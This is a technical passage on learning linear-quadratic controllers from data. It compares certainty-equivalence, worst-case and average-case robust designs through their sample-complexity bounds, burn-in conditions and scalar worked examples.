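The last step puts this gain error into the previous section's exact identity for the excess cost. If the gain error is small enough, the closed loop remains stable and the long-run state covariance stays bounded. For a system with m inputs, no more than it has states, and noise variance σ² in each state, the excess cost is then at most

200 σ² m Γ⁹ · τ²/(1 − γ²) · f²

The bound is quadratic in f and therefore in ε.

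The bound has the right power of ε, but its constant is very loose. In the scalar example, dividing both cost weights by 1000 makes R = 1 and Γ = 2.05 without changing any gain. In the original cost units, the bound is then about 4.4 × 10⁹ ε², roughly 140,000 times the true leading term of 31,300 ε².

With N experiments, ε is of order 1/√N, so the excess cost is of order 1/N. In linear regression, too, parameter errors of order 1/√N give excess prediction errors of order 1/N. The earlier guarantee by Dean and colleagues, for a controller designed to tolerate model error, was proportional to ε and so to 1/√N. Cutting the excess cost by a factor of ten takes ten times as much data at a 1/N rate and a hundred times as much at a 1/√N rate. Both rates are upper bounds, and a later analysis, covered in the next section, proves a 1/N rate for a worst-case design too.

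Mania and colleagues' result also explains an odd finding in earlier experiments by Dean and colleagues, who tested two robust designs, one that guaranteed a level of performance and one that guaranteed only stability. The stability-only design did better when the errors were small. Its stability constraint had stopped binding, so it returned the certainty-equivalent controller.

### Why other methods cannot do much better

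For a particular system, the quadratic approximation gives a large-sample excess cost of ½ tr(HF⁻¹)/N for certainty equivalence, where H is the sensitivity matrix and F is the Fisher information from one experiment. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* proves a finite-data version for a single recording of T steps from a stable system. With probability 1 − δ, the excess cost is at most a constant times log(n/δ) times tr(HF_T⁻¹), plus a remainder that shrinks as 1/T^(3/2), where n is the number of states and F_T is the Fisher information in the whole recording. The result holds for almost any way of choosing the inputs, provided they excite the system enough. Unlike a bound in terms of ε, tr(HF_T⁻¹) depends on the direction of the uncertainty, so poorly estimated directions do no harm if the control cost is insensitive to them.

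To show that this is close to the best possible, we need a lower bound that holds for every method. No positive lower bound can hold for every method on a single system, because a fixed gain might happen to be optimal there. The standard solution is the local minimax cost, which is the smallest worst-case expected excess cost that any method can achieve over all systems within a small distance of the true one. A fixed gain that happens to be optimal for the true system has a positive worst-case excess cost, because it is suboptimal for most nearby systems.

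The neighbourhood has to be wider than the data can resolve, or a method could do well without using the data. In *Task-Optimal Exploration* its radius shrinks as 1/T^(5/12), a little more slowly than the estimation error's 1/√T. But the worst case over all systems is uninformative, because it is infinite. *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2023) shows this even for stable systems with one state and one input, using the example a = 1 − g and b = g. As g shrinks, the system comes closer to instability and the input has less effect on it, and the difficulty of learning the right gain grows without limit.

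Lee and colleagues obtain their lower bound from the van Trees inequality, a Bayesian form of the Cramér–Rao inequality. Suppose that one parameter θ is unknown, and spread a smooth prior distribution over the neighbourhood. The worst excess cost in the neighbourhood is at least the average under this prior, so a lower bound on the average is enough. For any gain K̂ computed from the data, van Trees gives

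average of (K̂ − K(θ))² ≥ (average slope of K(θ))² / (N·F + J)

where J measures how concentrated the prior is. Unlike the Cramér–Rao inequality, this covers every rule for turning data into a gain, including rules that never estimate θ. Multiplying by the factors that convert a squared gain error into cost gives, to leading order,

worst excess cost nearby ≥ ½ H / (N·F + J)

When N·F is much larger than J, this is ½H/(N·F), exactly the large-sample cost of certainty equivalence.

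In the scalar example with b known, H is 62,600 and one 19-step experiment has F = 654. If the neighbourhood is all values of a between 1.04 and 1.06, the least informative prior on it has J = π²/0.01², about 98,700, which is as much information as 151 experiments provide. If H and F are roughly constant across the interval, then after 151 experiments the lower bound is 0.16 and the certainty-equivalent cost is about 0.32. After 1,510 experiments the bound is 91 per cent of the certainty-equivalent cost, so another method could reduce that cost by at most 9 per cent.

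The constants in the published theorems absorb the prior term. The 2026 LQG bound of Lee and colleagues has a coefficient of 1/4 on tr(HF⁻¹)/N, compared with 1/2 for certainty equivalence. *Task-Optimal Exploration* uses a direct Bayesian calculation instead of the van Trees inequality and gets 1/3. The 2023 bound has the looser form G/(8NTL̄) for N experiments of T steps. G is large when the best gain changes quickly with the parameters, and L̄ limits how much information about those parameters any experiment with a given input energy could collect. Because of L̄, the bound also covers experiments that choose each input in response to earlier data.

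In the LQG problem the controller sees only noisy, partial measurements, so certainty equivalence also fits a Kalman filter, which estimates the hidden state from past measurements and inputs. Hidden states can be relabelled without changing anything measurable, so Mania and colleagues measure the errors in the fitted matrices after aligning their coordinates with the true ones. They show that the excess cost is again of order ε². The lower bound is harder to prove because the controller now has memory and its cost is not a simple function of its parameters. Lee and colleagues handle this in the 2026 paper with the Youla parameterisation, which describes every stabilising linear controller by one stable system. The excess cost is exactly quadratic in that system, and the van Trees inequality applies again. The bound covers methods popular in reinforcement learning, such as feeding the controller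 a stack of recent measurements, so they cannot avoid the difficulty that partial measurement creates.

The optimality result applies only to large samples. Lee and colleagues point out that with little data, a fixed, cautious gain that suits the whole neighbourhood can beat every method that learns. The 2026 theorem also takes the experiment as given, so a designer can still reduce the cost by collecting better data, which increases F. Fujinami and colleagues prove that domain randomisation with a suitable sampling distribution reaches the same rate up to a constant, so certainty equivalence is not the only good choice.

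The bounds also assume that the true system belongs to the fitted model class. If the designer fixes one entry of B at a value that is wrong by e, the excess cost is of order e² times the corresponding sensitivity, no matter how many experiments follow. If the designer instead knows that some entries are zero, there are fewer parameters to estimate and the bound is smaller. The theorems compare linear controllers fixed before deployment, so they do not apply to a controller that keeps learning while it runs.

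### How close the estimate must be

The upper bounds all require a minimum amount of data, called the burn-in, because K̂ must stabilise the real system for its cost to be finite. Fujinami and colleagues give a sufficient burn-in for certainty equivalence that grows as ‖P‖¹⁰, where P is the Riccati solution for the true system. They scale the problem so that R is the identity and Q is at least the identity, and they use perturbation bounds from Simchowitz and Foster.

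Let δ be the distance between the estimated and true parameters. The perturbation bounds give ‖B(K̂ − K)‖ ≤ 32‖P‖^(7/2) δ. By a separate argument, the state covariance under K̂ stays below 2‖P‖ as long as ‖B(K̂ − K)‖ is at most ‖P‖^(−3/2)/8. Combining the two, K̂ is safe if

δ ≤ ‖P‖⁻⁵ / 256

Since δ shrinks as 1/√N, the number of experiments that guarantees this grows as the square of ‖P‖⁵.

This is an upper bound on the data needed, and Fujinami and colleagues say that their burn-in conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The difference can be large. In the scalar example, where ‖P‖ is 112.4, the bound on how fast B(K̂ − K) changes with â is about 480 million, while the true rate is 1.75. The table compares the largest underestimate of a that each argument allows. Its last column gives the number of 19-step experiments after which that error is three standard deviations, so that an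 estimate outside the limit would be rare.

| Basis for the limit | Largest safe error in â | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 0.034 | 12 |
| Gain bound of Mania and colleagues | 0.00024 | 240,000 |
| Fifth-power bound used by Fujinami and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10²³ |

All three limits are correct, because K̂ stabilises the system whenever the error is within any one of them. The last two differ by a factor of about a billion because the proofs bound the same quantities in different ways, so I would not use ‖P‖¹⁰ to predict how much data a given system needs. Comparing the exponents in two methods' burn-in conditions is also weak evidence of which method will fail first. Measured failure rates, covered in a later section, are better evidence.

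The bounds show that a burn-in exists and depends on the system, in part because a system with a high control cost even under the best gain tends to tolerate less estimation error. But a designer cannot compute P exactly before knowing A and B, so they would need a way to check even a tight version of the condition from data.

### The practical case and the missing warning

Much of the appeal of certainty equivalence comes from its simplicity and generality rather than its asymptotic performance. For LQR, the design takes one Riccati solve, and the designer doesn't have to choose a confidence level, a prior or a sampling distribution. Certainty equivalence also works with any planner that accepts a model. Fujinami and colleagues apply it to a pendulum, a nonlinear system with no Riccati solution, by planning a short trajectory with the fitted model and replanning as the pendulum moves. The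 optimality theorem in *Task-Optimal Exploration* also extends beyond LQR to decision problems in which the loss and the best decision both vary smoothly with the parameters, and its full version covers some nonlinear systems.

Fitting a model also uses data efficiently. Tsiamis and colleagues describe Tu and Recht's comparison of certainty equivalence with REINFORCE, a method that improves the gain directly by estimating the slope of the cost from noisy trials, without fitting a model. In a simplified LQR problem with no penalty on effort, REINFORCE needed more data by a factor that grows polynomially with the size of the system. Certainty equivalence also does well when the controller must learn while it operates, if it adds some random exploration. A later section covers this setting.

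The main objection is that the design calculation does not reveal failures. K̂ always stabilises the nominal model, so checking the nominal closed loop cannot detect a bad estimate. The predicted cost cannot detect one either, as the scalar example showed.

Certainty equivalence does not use Σ, but the least squares fit provides it, so a designer can check the gain after computing it. In the scalar example, the gain from â = 1.01 is −0.0425, which stabilises the system only if a is below 1.0425. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.039, so the 95 per cent interval for a extends up to 1.087 and the gain fails the check. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the gain leaves the real system unstable is about 20 per cent.

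With several states, the designer can sample models from the posterior and compute the eigenvalues of each closed loop under K̂. Fujinami and colleagues use the same eigenvalue test inside their domain randomisation algorithm, where it excludes sampled models that the current gain does not stabilise. If 300 independent samples are all stable, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 1 per cent of the posterior is unstable. To cover a whole confidence set rather than a sample, the designer can reuse P̂, which is a Lyapunov matrix for the nominal closed loop M̂ = Â + B̂K̂. Every model in the set is stable under K̂ if

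‖P̂^½ M̂ P̂^(−½)‖ + ‖P̂^½ Δ P̂^(−½)‖ < 1

for every possible change Δ in the closed loop. This condition is exact for one state. With more states it is only sufficient, so it can reject a gain that is actually safe.

Even an exact check rejects good gains when data are scarce. Suppose the 19-step experiment had given â = 1.05, the true value. The gain would be optimal and would stabilise every system with a below 1.106, but the check would fail because the interval would extend to 1.127. After 12 experiments the standard deviation falls to 0.011, so the interval around 1.05 ends at 1.072 and the same gain passes.

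A check like this lets the designer test the unknown burn-in condition on the data at hand, but the test is only as reliable as the confidence set's description of the real errors. The check covers only stability, so a gain that passes may still perform far worse than the nominal model predicts. If the gain fails, the designer still needs another controller or more data.

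## Designing for the worst plausible model

A stability check can reject the certainty-equivalent gain, but it does not provide a better one. Worst-case design finds one by minimising the highest cost across the models in the confidence set. Any gain with a finite worst-case cost stabilises every model in the set, so it also stabilises the real system if that system is in the set.

The argument for worst-case design is that an unstable closed loop has infinite cost, which good performance on other models cannot offset. An engineer who makes one recording and installs one controller gets a single outcome rather than an average. After the 19-step experiment on the scalar system, nearly one estimate in five leads to an unstable closed loop, and many designers would give up some performance to lower that rate. Worst-case design also avoids the infinite average cost that a Gaussian posterior produces,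 because it needs only a bounded set of models, without probabilities assigned to them.

### Worst-case cost and worst-case excess cost

Let G be the confidence set, J(K, θ) the average cost of gain K on the system with parameters θ, and K(θ) the best gain for that system. The standard problem is to minimise the worst-case cost:

min over K of max over θ in G of J(K, θ)

Fujinami and colleagues analyse a variant that minimises the worst-case excess cost:

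min over K of max over θ in G of [ J(K, θ) − J(K(θ), θ) ]

The least favourable model for worst-case cost usually has a high cost even under its own optimal gain. For worst-case excess cost, it is a model for which the chosen gain is far from optimal, which can be an easily controlled system where a strong gain wastes effort.

In the scalar example, the estimate â = 1.01 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.933 to 1.087. The cost of a fixed gain is highest at the upper end, so minimising the worst-case cost gives the certainty-equivalent gain for a = 1.087. Minimising the worst-case excess cost gives a weaker gain, because it balances the excess cost at the upper end against the excess cost on the easy systems below a = 1. The table also shows an experiment that happened to estimate a exactly. The best achievable cost is 112.

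| Design | Gain if â = 1.01 | True cost | Gain if â = 1.05 | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | infinite | −0.106 | 112 |
| Worst-case excess cost | −0.122 | 114 | −0.172 | 133 |
| Worst-case cost | −0.171 | 133 | −0.242 | 172 |

Both worst-case designs stabilise the real system when the estimate is bad. With the good estimate, they raise the cost by 19 and 53 per cent, but the worst-case cost design leaves the real system unstable only if â falls below about 0.939, which happens in about 0.2 per cent of experiments.

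With b known, one gain can stabilise any interval of a narrower than 2, because setting K to minus the midpoint keeps the closed-loop coefficient between −1 and 1. Fujinami and colleagues show that the best gain for one of the models often stabilises them all. For any set of values inside [0.3, 1.8], the LQR gain for the largest value keeps the closed-loop coefficient below 0.97 in magnitude for every member. For example, the gain for a = 1.8 is −1.245, which gives closed-loop coefficients from −0.945 at a = 0.3 to 0.555 at a = 1.8. An estimate of 0.7 with an interval from 0.3 to 1.1 would therefore lead to a stabilising gain, even though the estimate is 0.35 too low. Certainty equivalence fails to stabilise the system once the estimate is more than 0.034 too low.

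### Why the exact problem is hard

With one state, the designer only has to check the ends of the interval. With several states, the worst model can be anywhere in the set. Consider two possible closed-loop matrices:

[ 0.5  2 ; 0  0.5 ] and [ 0.5  0 ; 2  0.5 ]

Every eigenvalue of both matrices is 0.5, so both loops are stable. Their average, [ 0.5  1 ; 1  0.5 ], has an eigenvalue of 1.5 and is unstable. Stability at the corners of a confidence set therefore doesn't guarantee stability for the models between them. The designer also has to choose K, and the cost is not convex in K.

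Dean and colleagues describe controller design under this kind of parameter uncertainty as computationally intractable. Good heuristics exist, but it is hard to determine how the resulting controller's performance depends on the size of the model errors. The methods below instead minimise an upper bound on the worst-case cost, which keeps the stability guarantee but makes the controller more cautious than the exact solution would be.

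### Coarse-ID control step by step

Dean and colleagues call their procedure Coarse-ID control. It begins with a least squares fit and two error bounds, ‖Â − A‖ ≤ ε_A and ‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ ε_B. For N independent runs with n states, m inputs, noise of standard deviation σ_w and random inputs of standard deviation σ_u, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ 16 (σ_w/σ_u) √( (n + 2m) log(36/δ) / N )

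with a similar bound for A that is smaller when inputs and noise move the state strongly in every direction. The rate is right but the constant is large. For their test system, with three states, three inputs and B equal to the identity, 120 runs give a bound of about 11 on the error in B at 95 per cent confidence. The actual standard deviation of each entry is about 0.09. In their experiments they used the bootstrap instead, which gave bounds about twice the true errors.

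The next step replaces the gain with a different set of design variables. In closed loop, the state and input are sums of responses to past disturbances:

xₜ = Φₓ(1) wₜ₋₁ + Φₓ(2) wₜ₋₂ + …
uₜ = Φᵤ(1) wₜ₋₁ + Φᵤ(2) wₜ₋₂ + …

For a constant gain, Φₓ(k) = (A + BK)^(k−1) and Φᵤ(k) = KΦₓ(k). The powers of A + BK are what make the cost awkward as a function of K. As a function of the responses, the cost is a convex quadratic, and the system equation becomes a set of linear constraints:

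Φₓ(1) = I,  Φₓ(k+1) = AΦₓ(k) + BΦᵤ(k)

System Level Synthesis optimises over the responses and then recovers a controller from them. This works because every stable set of responses that satisfies the constraints can be produced by some controller, though that controller may need memory of past states.

The responses are designed for the nominal model, so the designer needs to know what they do on the real system. Let Δ_A = Â − A and Δ_B = B̂ − B. The real system equation can then be written as

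xₜ₊₁ = Âxₜ + B̂uₜ + w̃ₜ,  where w̃ₜ = wₜ − Δ_A xₜ − Δ_B uₜ

The real system therefore behaves exactly like the nominal model with a modified disturbance w̃. But xₜ and uₜ are themselves responses to earlier values of w̃, so part of each disturbance returns through the model error:

w̃ₜ = wₜ − Σₖ (Δ_A Φₓ(k) + Δ_B Φᵤ(k)) w̃ₜ₋ₖ

Let γ be a bound on how much one trip round this loop can amplify a signal at any frequency. If γ < 1, the repeated trips form a convergent series, and w̃ is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times as large as w. This is the small-gain argument. It proves stability, and it also bounds the cost:

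J(real system) ≤ J(nominal model) / (1 − γ)²

Dean and colleagues work with the square root of the average cost, so their factor is 1/(1 − γ). They define γ as the largest amplification, over all frequencies, of the two responses stacked together with weights √2 ε_A and √2 ε_B. The designer can compute γ because it depends only on the design variables and the error bounds.

In the scalar example with b known, the small-gain condition is exact for stability, because γ = ε_A/(1 − |â + K|) is below 1 exactly when K stabilises the whole interval. The cost bound is looser. For â = 1.01 and ε_A = 0.077, the constant gain that minimises the bound is −0.238, which gives a bound of 324. The highest cost with this gain over the interval is 206, compared with 187 for the exact worst-case design. On the real system, the cost with this gain is 169, compared with 133 for the exact design.

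### Turning the bound into a semidefinite program

For a fixed limit on γ, minimising the nominal cost is a convex problem. The designer solves it for different limits between 0 and 1 and keeps the one that gives the lowest bound. The problem involves infinitely many responses, and Dean and colleagues give two ways to make it finite.

One approach is to keep only the first L responses and treat the rest as additional model error. In experiments, L = 32 was enough, and in theory L needs to grow only logarithmically as the errors shrink.

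The other approach restricts the design to constant gains and uses linear matrix inequalities. A linear matrix inequality requires a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to be positive semidefinite. A semidefinite program minimises a linear objective under such constraints, and standard solvers handle it in polynomial time. The main unknowns are a matrix X, which bounds the state covariance, and Z = KX, where K is the gain. Solving for Z instead of K removes the product of unknowns KX, and the gain is then K = ZX⁻¹. Using the same X in both the cost bound and the robustness constraint makes the design somewhat more conservative, and the constant gains have a slightly higher control cost in the experiments, but the program is smaller.

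### A guarantee that is linear in the error

The proof of the performance guarantee compares the computed controller with K, the best gain for the real system. Let g be the largest amplification from disturbance to state in the best closed loop. For one state, g = 1/(1 − |a + bK|). Let

ζ = (ε_A + ε_B‖K‖) g

If ζ is small, K also stabilises the nominal model, where the square root of its cost is at most 1/(1 − ζ) times the optimum. Its γ there is at most √2ζ/(1 − ζ), so it is one of the candidates in the robust design problem. The computed controller minimises the bound, so its bound is no higher than the bound for K. Multiplying the factors gives

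√J(computed) ≤ √J(best) / (1 − (1 + √2)ζ)

When ζ is at most 1/5, the square root of the cost exceeds its optimum by a fraction of at most 5ζ. This bound grows linearly with the model errors, which shrink as 1/√N.

In the scalar example, g is 17.8, so the theorem requires ε_A to be at most 0.011. Three standard deviations of the estimation error shrink to that limit after about 110 of the 19-step experiments. By the same measure, the certainty-equivalence proofs in the previous section required at least 240,000. But at ζ = 1/5 the theorem allows a cost 3.7 times the optimum, so with 110 experiments it guarantees stability and only a loose bound on cost.

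The approach extends to LQG. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only systems that are stable without control. Zhang, Ukil and colleagues remove that restriction in *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (2021) by writing an unstable system as a ratio of two stable ones and bounding the error in each. Their performance gap shrinks as √(log T / T) for a recording of length T. They treat robustness as more important here than in LQR because optimal LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margin.

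### What norm bounds leave out

Separate bounds on A and B ignore the correlation between their errors. Suppose the data are 1,000 transitions from a scalar system with noise variance 1 and state variance 10, running under an old controller, u = −0.5x, plus a small random input of variance 0.01. The standard deviation of the error is 0.158 for a and 0.316 for b, but the errors almost cancel in the closed-loop coefficient a − 0.5b, where the standard deviation is only 0.01. A designer who keeps only the separate bounds has to allow for an error of 0.158 + 0.5 × 0.316 = 0.32, about 30 times the actual standard deviation. Modares (2026), in *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization*, explains that separate bounds assume both worst cases at once, even though the same noise caused both errors.

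The confidence ellipsoid keeps this information. Umenberger and colleagues design for a set shaped by the recorded data. For a gain K, they look for a single matrix S such that

S ⪰ (A + BK) S (A + BK)ᵀ + W

holds for every model in the set, where ⪰ means that the difference is positive semidefinite. S is then at least as large as the state covariance of every model, so tr(QS) + tr(RKSKᵀ) is an upper bound on the worst-case cost. This is an infinite number of constraints, one for each model, but a known theorem on quadratic matrix inequalities reduces them to one linear matrix inequality with one extra scalar unknown. The designer solves a single semidefinite program and does not have to search over γ.

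The theorem needs a set slightly larger than the ellipsoid, which makes the design conservative, and using one S for all models makes it more so. Neither effect occurs when there is only one state, so in the scalar example this method finds the exact worst-case gain of −0.171. The amount of computation that Umenberger and colleagues report grows roughly as the sixth power of the system's size. Doubling the numbers of states and inputs therefore multiplies it by about 64, compared with about 8 for solving a Riccati equation.

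Norm bounds also ignore that the model error is constant. The small-gain argument uses only a limit on how much the error amplifies a signal. Dean and colleagues point out that it does not use the error's linearity or the fact that it is the same at every step, so it also guards against errors that change over time to do the most damage. The structured singular value is the standard tool for using more of this information. It measures how large an error of a specified form must be to destabilise the loop, which excludes errors that could not occur. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so engineers rely on bounds and heuristics.

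### The 1/N guarantee

Fujinami and colleagues prove a faster rate for the worst-case excess cost design. With probability 1 − δ, its excess cost on the real system is at most

64 (d + log(2/δ)) ‖HF⁻¹‖ / N

plus a remainder that shrinks as 1/N^(3/2). Here d is the number of parameters. If the real system is in G, the excess cost there is no higher than the worst excess cost over G. The worst-case design minimises that worst value, so the value is no higher than it would be with the best gain for some member of G. Excess cost is quadratic in the parameter error, so it shrinks with the square of the ellipsoid's width, which is proportional to 1/N.

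Ignoring constants, the leading term is d‖HF⁻¹‖/N for worst-case design and tr(HF⁻¹)/N for certainty equivalence. If HF⁻¹ is diagonal with the earlier example's values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, the numerators are 0.3 and 0.12, respectively. Adding nine parameters that do not affect the gain would raise the worst-case numerator to 1.2.

Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that this gap is real, because a worst-case design responds to the single worst direction of error, but they do not have a lower bound to prove it. A symmetry argument suggests the opposite for a design that minimises the worst-case excess cost. With plentiful data, the ellipsoid is small and centred on the estimate, and the excess cost is approximately a quadratic form in the difference between the design parameters and the true ones. The centre of the ellipsoid minimises the largest value of this form, so the design should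 approach certainty equivalence and have the same leading term.

The argument does not apply to the worst-case cost, which rises steadily towards the models that are harder to control. In the scalar example, minimising the worst-case cost always means designing for a model 1.96 standard deviations above the estimate. The expected excess cost is 1 + 1.96² = 4.8 times that of certainty equivalence, however much data there is. In the simulations described in a later section, the worst-case controllers converged more slowly than certainty equivalence, but the approximations needed to compute them could also explain this.

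### A weaker burn-in condition

Fujinami and colleagues prove a burn-in for worst-case design that depends on a property they call robust stabilisability. A system has this property with constants M and r if every set of models within distance r of it has a member whose best gain keeps the state covariance below M on all the models in the set. The burn-in grows as the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r², compared with ‖P‖¹⁰ for certainty equivalence. General perturbation bounds guarantee only r = ‖P‖⁻⁵/256, which makes 1/r² proportional to ‖P‖¹⁰, but r can be much larger for a particular system. In the scalar example, the general bound gives r = 2 × 10⁻¹³ and M = 225, whereas the interval [0.3, 1.8] gives r = 0.75 and M = 20.

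With the constants in the proof, one 19-step experiment satisfies the 1/r² condition in this example, while the ‖P‖⁴ condition requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ experiments. That is far fewer than the 10²⁴ in the corresponding theorem for certainty equivalence, but still useless as a guide to practice. The ‖P‖⁴ condition keeps the confidence set small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, which is necessary for the 1/N rate but not for stability. Stability requires only that the confidence set contain the real system and be narrow enough for one gain to stabilise every system in it.

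### Certificates computed directly from data

Some methods skip the fitted model and write the closed loop in terms of the recorded data. The record satisfies X₊ = [A B]Z + E, as in the least squares derivation, where E is the noise. For any gain K, there is a matrix Γ that satisfies

[ I ; K ] = (ZZᵀ/N) Γ

Substituting this into the system equation gives

A + BK = (X₊Zᵀ/N − EZᵀ/N) Γ

The only unknown on the right-hand side is the noise that occurred during the experiment. The designer bounds it with high probability and looks for a Γ that gives a stable closed loop for every noise record within the bound.

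Modares, Charalambous and Modares (2026), in *Data-Driven Stochastic LQR Control with Probabilistic Guarantees and Uncertainty Refinement*, compare this covariance form with a trajectory form that uses the raw records, A + BK = (X₊ − E)Γ′ with [ I ; K ] = ZΓ′. In the trajectory form, X₊ and E both grow as √N, so the uncertainty never becomes small relative to the known part. In the covariance form, the noise averages out against the recorded states and inputs, so the relative uncertainty shrinks towards zero. They find that each form has advantages, depending on how much data there is.

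Their method also works without direct measurements of the state, by stacking recent inputs and outputs into a substitute state. They reduce the design to a convex program. If the program has a solution, the controller is stable with a stated probability, meaning that the average state goes to zero and the state covariance settles at a finite value. The guarantee assumes Gaussian noise of known covariance and a prior distribution for the system matrices.

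Direct design is closer to model-based design than its name suggests. When the state is measured, the known part of the covariance form, X₊ZᵀΓ/N, equals Â + B̂K, where  and B̂ are the least squares estimates. The unknown part is the least squares error. The benefit comes from bounding that error as a whole instead of in two separate parts.

Modares considers the case where the noise covariances are also unknown. Noise in the state measurements biases least squares because the same measurement error appears in both the recorded state and the equation's noise term. Using the previous measurement instead of the current one when forming the averages removes this bias. Each candidate model implies exactly one noise sequence for the recording, so the method discards any model whose implied noise is implausibly large or too closely related to past measurements. The surviving models give a tighter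 bound on the noise covariance, which in turn rules out more models. The sets of surviving models stay nested and contain the real system with a stated probability, provided the initial set contained it.

### Reducing the conservatism

The main objection to worst-case design is that it gives up performance to guard against models that are unlikely or impossible. Part of this loss comes from the size of the model set. In the scalar example with â = 1.05, the design that minimizes worst-case cost has a cost of 172 with the interval of 1.96 standard deviations. The finite-sample set that Fujinami and colleagues use extends to 8.7 standard deviations for one parameter, which raises the cost to about 525. The set shrinks when designers compute the interval from the posterior or with a bootstrap, keep the joint shape of the errors, or discard models that are inconsistent with the data.

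The designer can also demand less within the set. The stability-only design that Dean and colleagues tested minimises the nominal cost subject only to γ ≤ 0.999. Its excess cost was nearly ten times smaller than when they optimised the full bound, but they have no performance guarantee for it. The scalar example with â = 1.01 shows why it can do well, and what the designer gives up:

| Limit on γ | Gain | Cost on the real system | Highest cost in the interval |
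|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −0.087 | 118 | 55,000 |
| 0.7 | −0.119 | 114 | 236 |
| 0.5 | −0.163 | 129 | 188 |
| 0.34 (minimises the bound) | −0.238 | 169 | 206 |

With the loosest limit, the cost is close to optimal on the real system but enormous at the upper end of the interval, where the closed loop is barely stable. A limit of 0.5 almost matches the exact worst-case design. Optimising the bound gives a gain that does worse than the 0.5 limit on both measures, so the full bound is too pessimistic here. A designer who wants some protection against high cost as well as instability could set the limit between 0.5 and 0.7 in this example, though the right range will differ between systems.

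If the data are too poor, the robust design problem has no solution, and the solver reports that it is infeasible. Dean and colleagues count this as an advantage over certainty equivalence, which returns a gain in every case. With several states, the problem can be infeasible even when a stabilising gain exists, because the small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary. In other cases, no fixed gain can stabilise every model in the set. This happens if the plausible values of a include some above 1 and the interval for b contains zero, because the data then do not determine which way the input pushes the state. The designer needs another experiment with larger inputs.

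## Designing for the average plausible model

Worst-case design gives equal weight to every model in the confidence set, although some are far more plausible than others. In the scalar example with â = 1.01, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is a = 1.087. The posterior density there is about a seventh of its value at the centre, yet the gain that minimises the worst-case cost depends on that endpoint alone. Average-case design uses the whole distribution. It chooses the gain K that minimises

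E[ J(K, θ) ]

where the expectation is over the posterior. If the posterior is right, no other fixed gain has a lower expected cost for an engineer who will install one controller on one unknown system.

### Keeping the average finite

A Gaussian posterior gives every gain an infinite average cost, so the designer has to change the problem slightly. One option is to use a finite horizon, but its length then determines how much an unstable closed loop affects the average. If the closed-loop coefficient is 1.02, the squared state grows by a factor of 2.2 over 20 steps and about 2,750 over 200, so a 20-step design would barely penalize the instability.

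Another option is to cut off the tails of the posterior. The table compares gains for the scalar example after the 19-step experiment. The lowest achievable cost is 112.

| Design | Gain if â = 1.01 | True cost | Gain if â = 1.05 | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | infinite | −0.106 | 112 |
| Average, normal cut at 95% | −0.101 | 113 | −0.155 | 126 |
| Average, uniform over the 95% interval | −0.113 | 113 | −0.168 | 132 |
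| Average, normal cut at 99.9% | −0.140 | 120 | −0.183 | 139 |
| Worst-case cost over the 95% interval | −0.171 | 133 | −0.242 | 172 |

The average-case gains all lie between those of certainty equivalence and the worst-case cost design. They stabilise the real system when the estimate is bad and have a lower control cost than the worst-case design when it is good. If estimates are normally distributed around 1.05, the average-case design with the 95 per cent cut-off leaves the real system unstable just under 2 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 20 per cent for certainty equivalence and 0.2 per cent for the worst-case cost design. Moving the cut-off from 95 to 99.9 per cent strengthens the gain by almost 40 per cent when â = 1.01.

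He and colleagues avoid infinite costs in another way. They replace the excess cost with its quadratic approximation, which is finite even for a gain that leaves the system unstable. The average-case gain then has an explicit formula. For one state and one input it is

K = Σ pᵢWᵢKᵢ / Σ pᵢWᵢ

where the sum runs over a grid of candidate models, Kᵢ is the best gain for model i, pᵢ is the likelihood of the data under that model, and Wᵢ is the cost of a unit squared gain error. The designer can compute every Kᵢ and Wᵢ in advance. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so with more than a few parameters the method needs random sampling.

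However, the quadratic approximation removes the main reason for caution near instability. For the scalar example with â = 1.01, the formula gives a gain of about −0.050, which leaves the real system on the edge of instability. He et al. tested the rule on systems that are stable without control, where this weakness matters much less.

### Convex bounds on a sampled average

With several states, the average over a truncated posterior has no closed form. *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis* approximates it with samples. The designer draws many models from the posterior, discards the least plausible few per cent and any model that no controller can stabilise, and keeps M of the rest. For each remaining model, a matrix Xᵢ bounds the future cost:

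Xᵢ ⪰ (Aᵢ + BᵢK)ᵀ Xᵢ (Aᵢ + BᵢK) + Q + KᵀRK

We choose K and all the Xᵢ together to minimise the average of tr(XᵢW). The problem is not convex because the constraint multiplies K by Xᵢ. With only one model, a change of variables removes the product, as in the worst-case semidefinite program. With several models, the same change of variables would produce a different K for each.

The algorithm first makes all the models share one matrix X. This makes the problem convex but very conservative, so its solution serves only as a starting point. The algorithm then gives each model its own Xᵢ and rewrites the constraint so that the only nonconvex term is the inverse Xᵢ⁻¹, which it replaces with its tangent at the current solution. For a positive number x, the tangent to 1/x at x₀ is 2/x₀ − x/x₀², which never exceeds 1/x. The replacement therefore makes the constraint stricter, and the new problem gives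 a convex upper bound on the sampled cost. The bound is exact at the current gain, so minimising it cannot raise the cost. The algorithm repeats this step until the cost stops falling, which in practice gives a local minimum.

A gain that stabilises every sampled model may not stabilise the models between them, since two stable matrices can have an unstable average, as the previous section showed. The paper proves that if one shared X certifies all the samples, K stabilises every model in their convex hull. The starting gain has this property, but the improved gain may lose it.

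von Rohr and colleagues add a probabilistic guarantee. They learn a Gaussian process model of a nonlinear system and differentiate it at the operating point, which gives a normal distribution over A and B. They then truncate this distribution and run the same algorithm. For the starting gain, a theorem on convex programs with random constraints tells the designer how many samples to draw:

M ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2n² + nm

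With probability at least 1 − β, the gain then destabilises models that make up at most a fraction ε of the truncated posterior's probability mass. For a system with three states and three inputs, the formula gives 188 samples when ε = 0.02 and β = 0.2.

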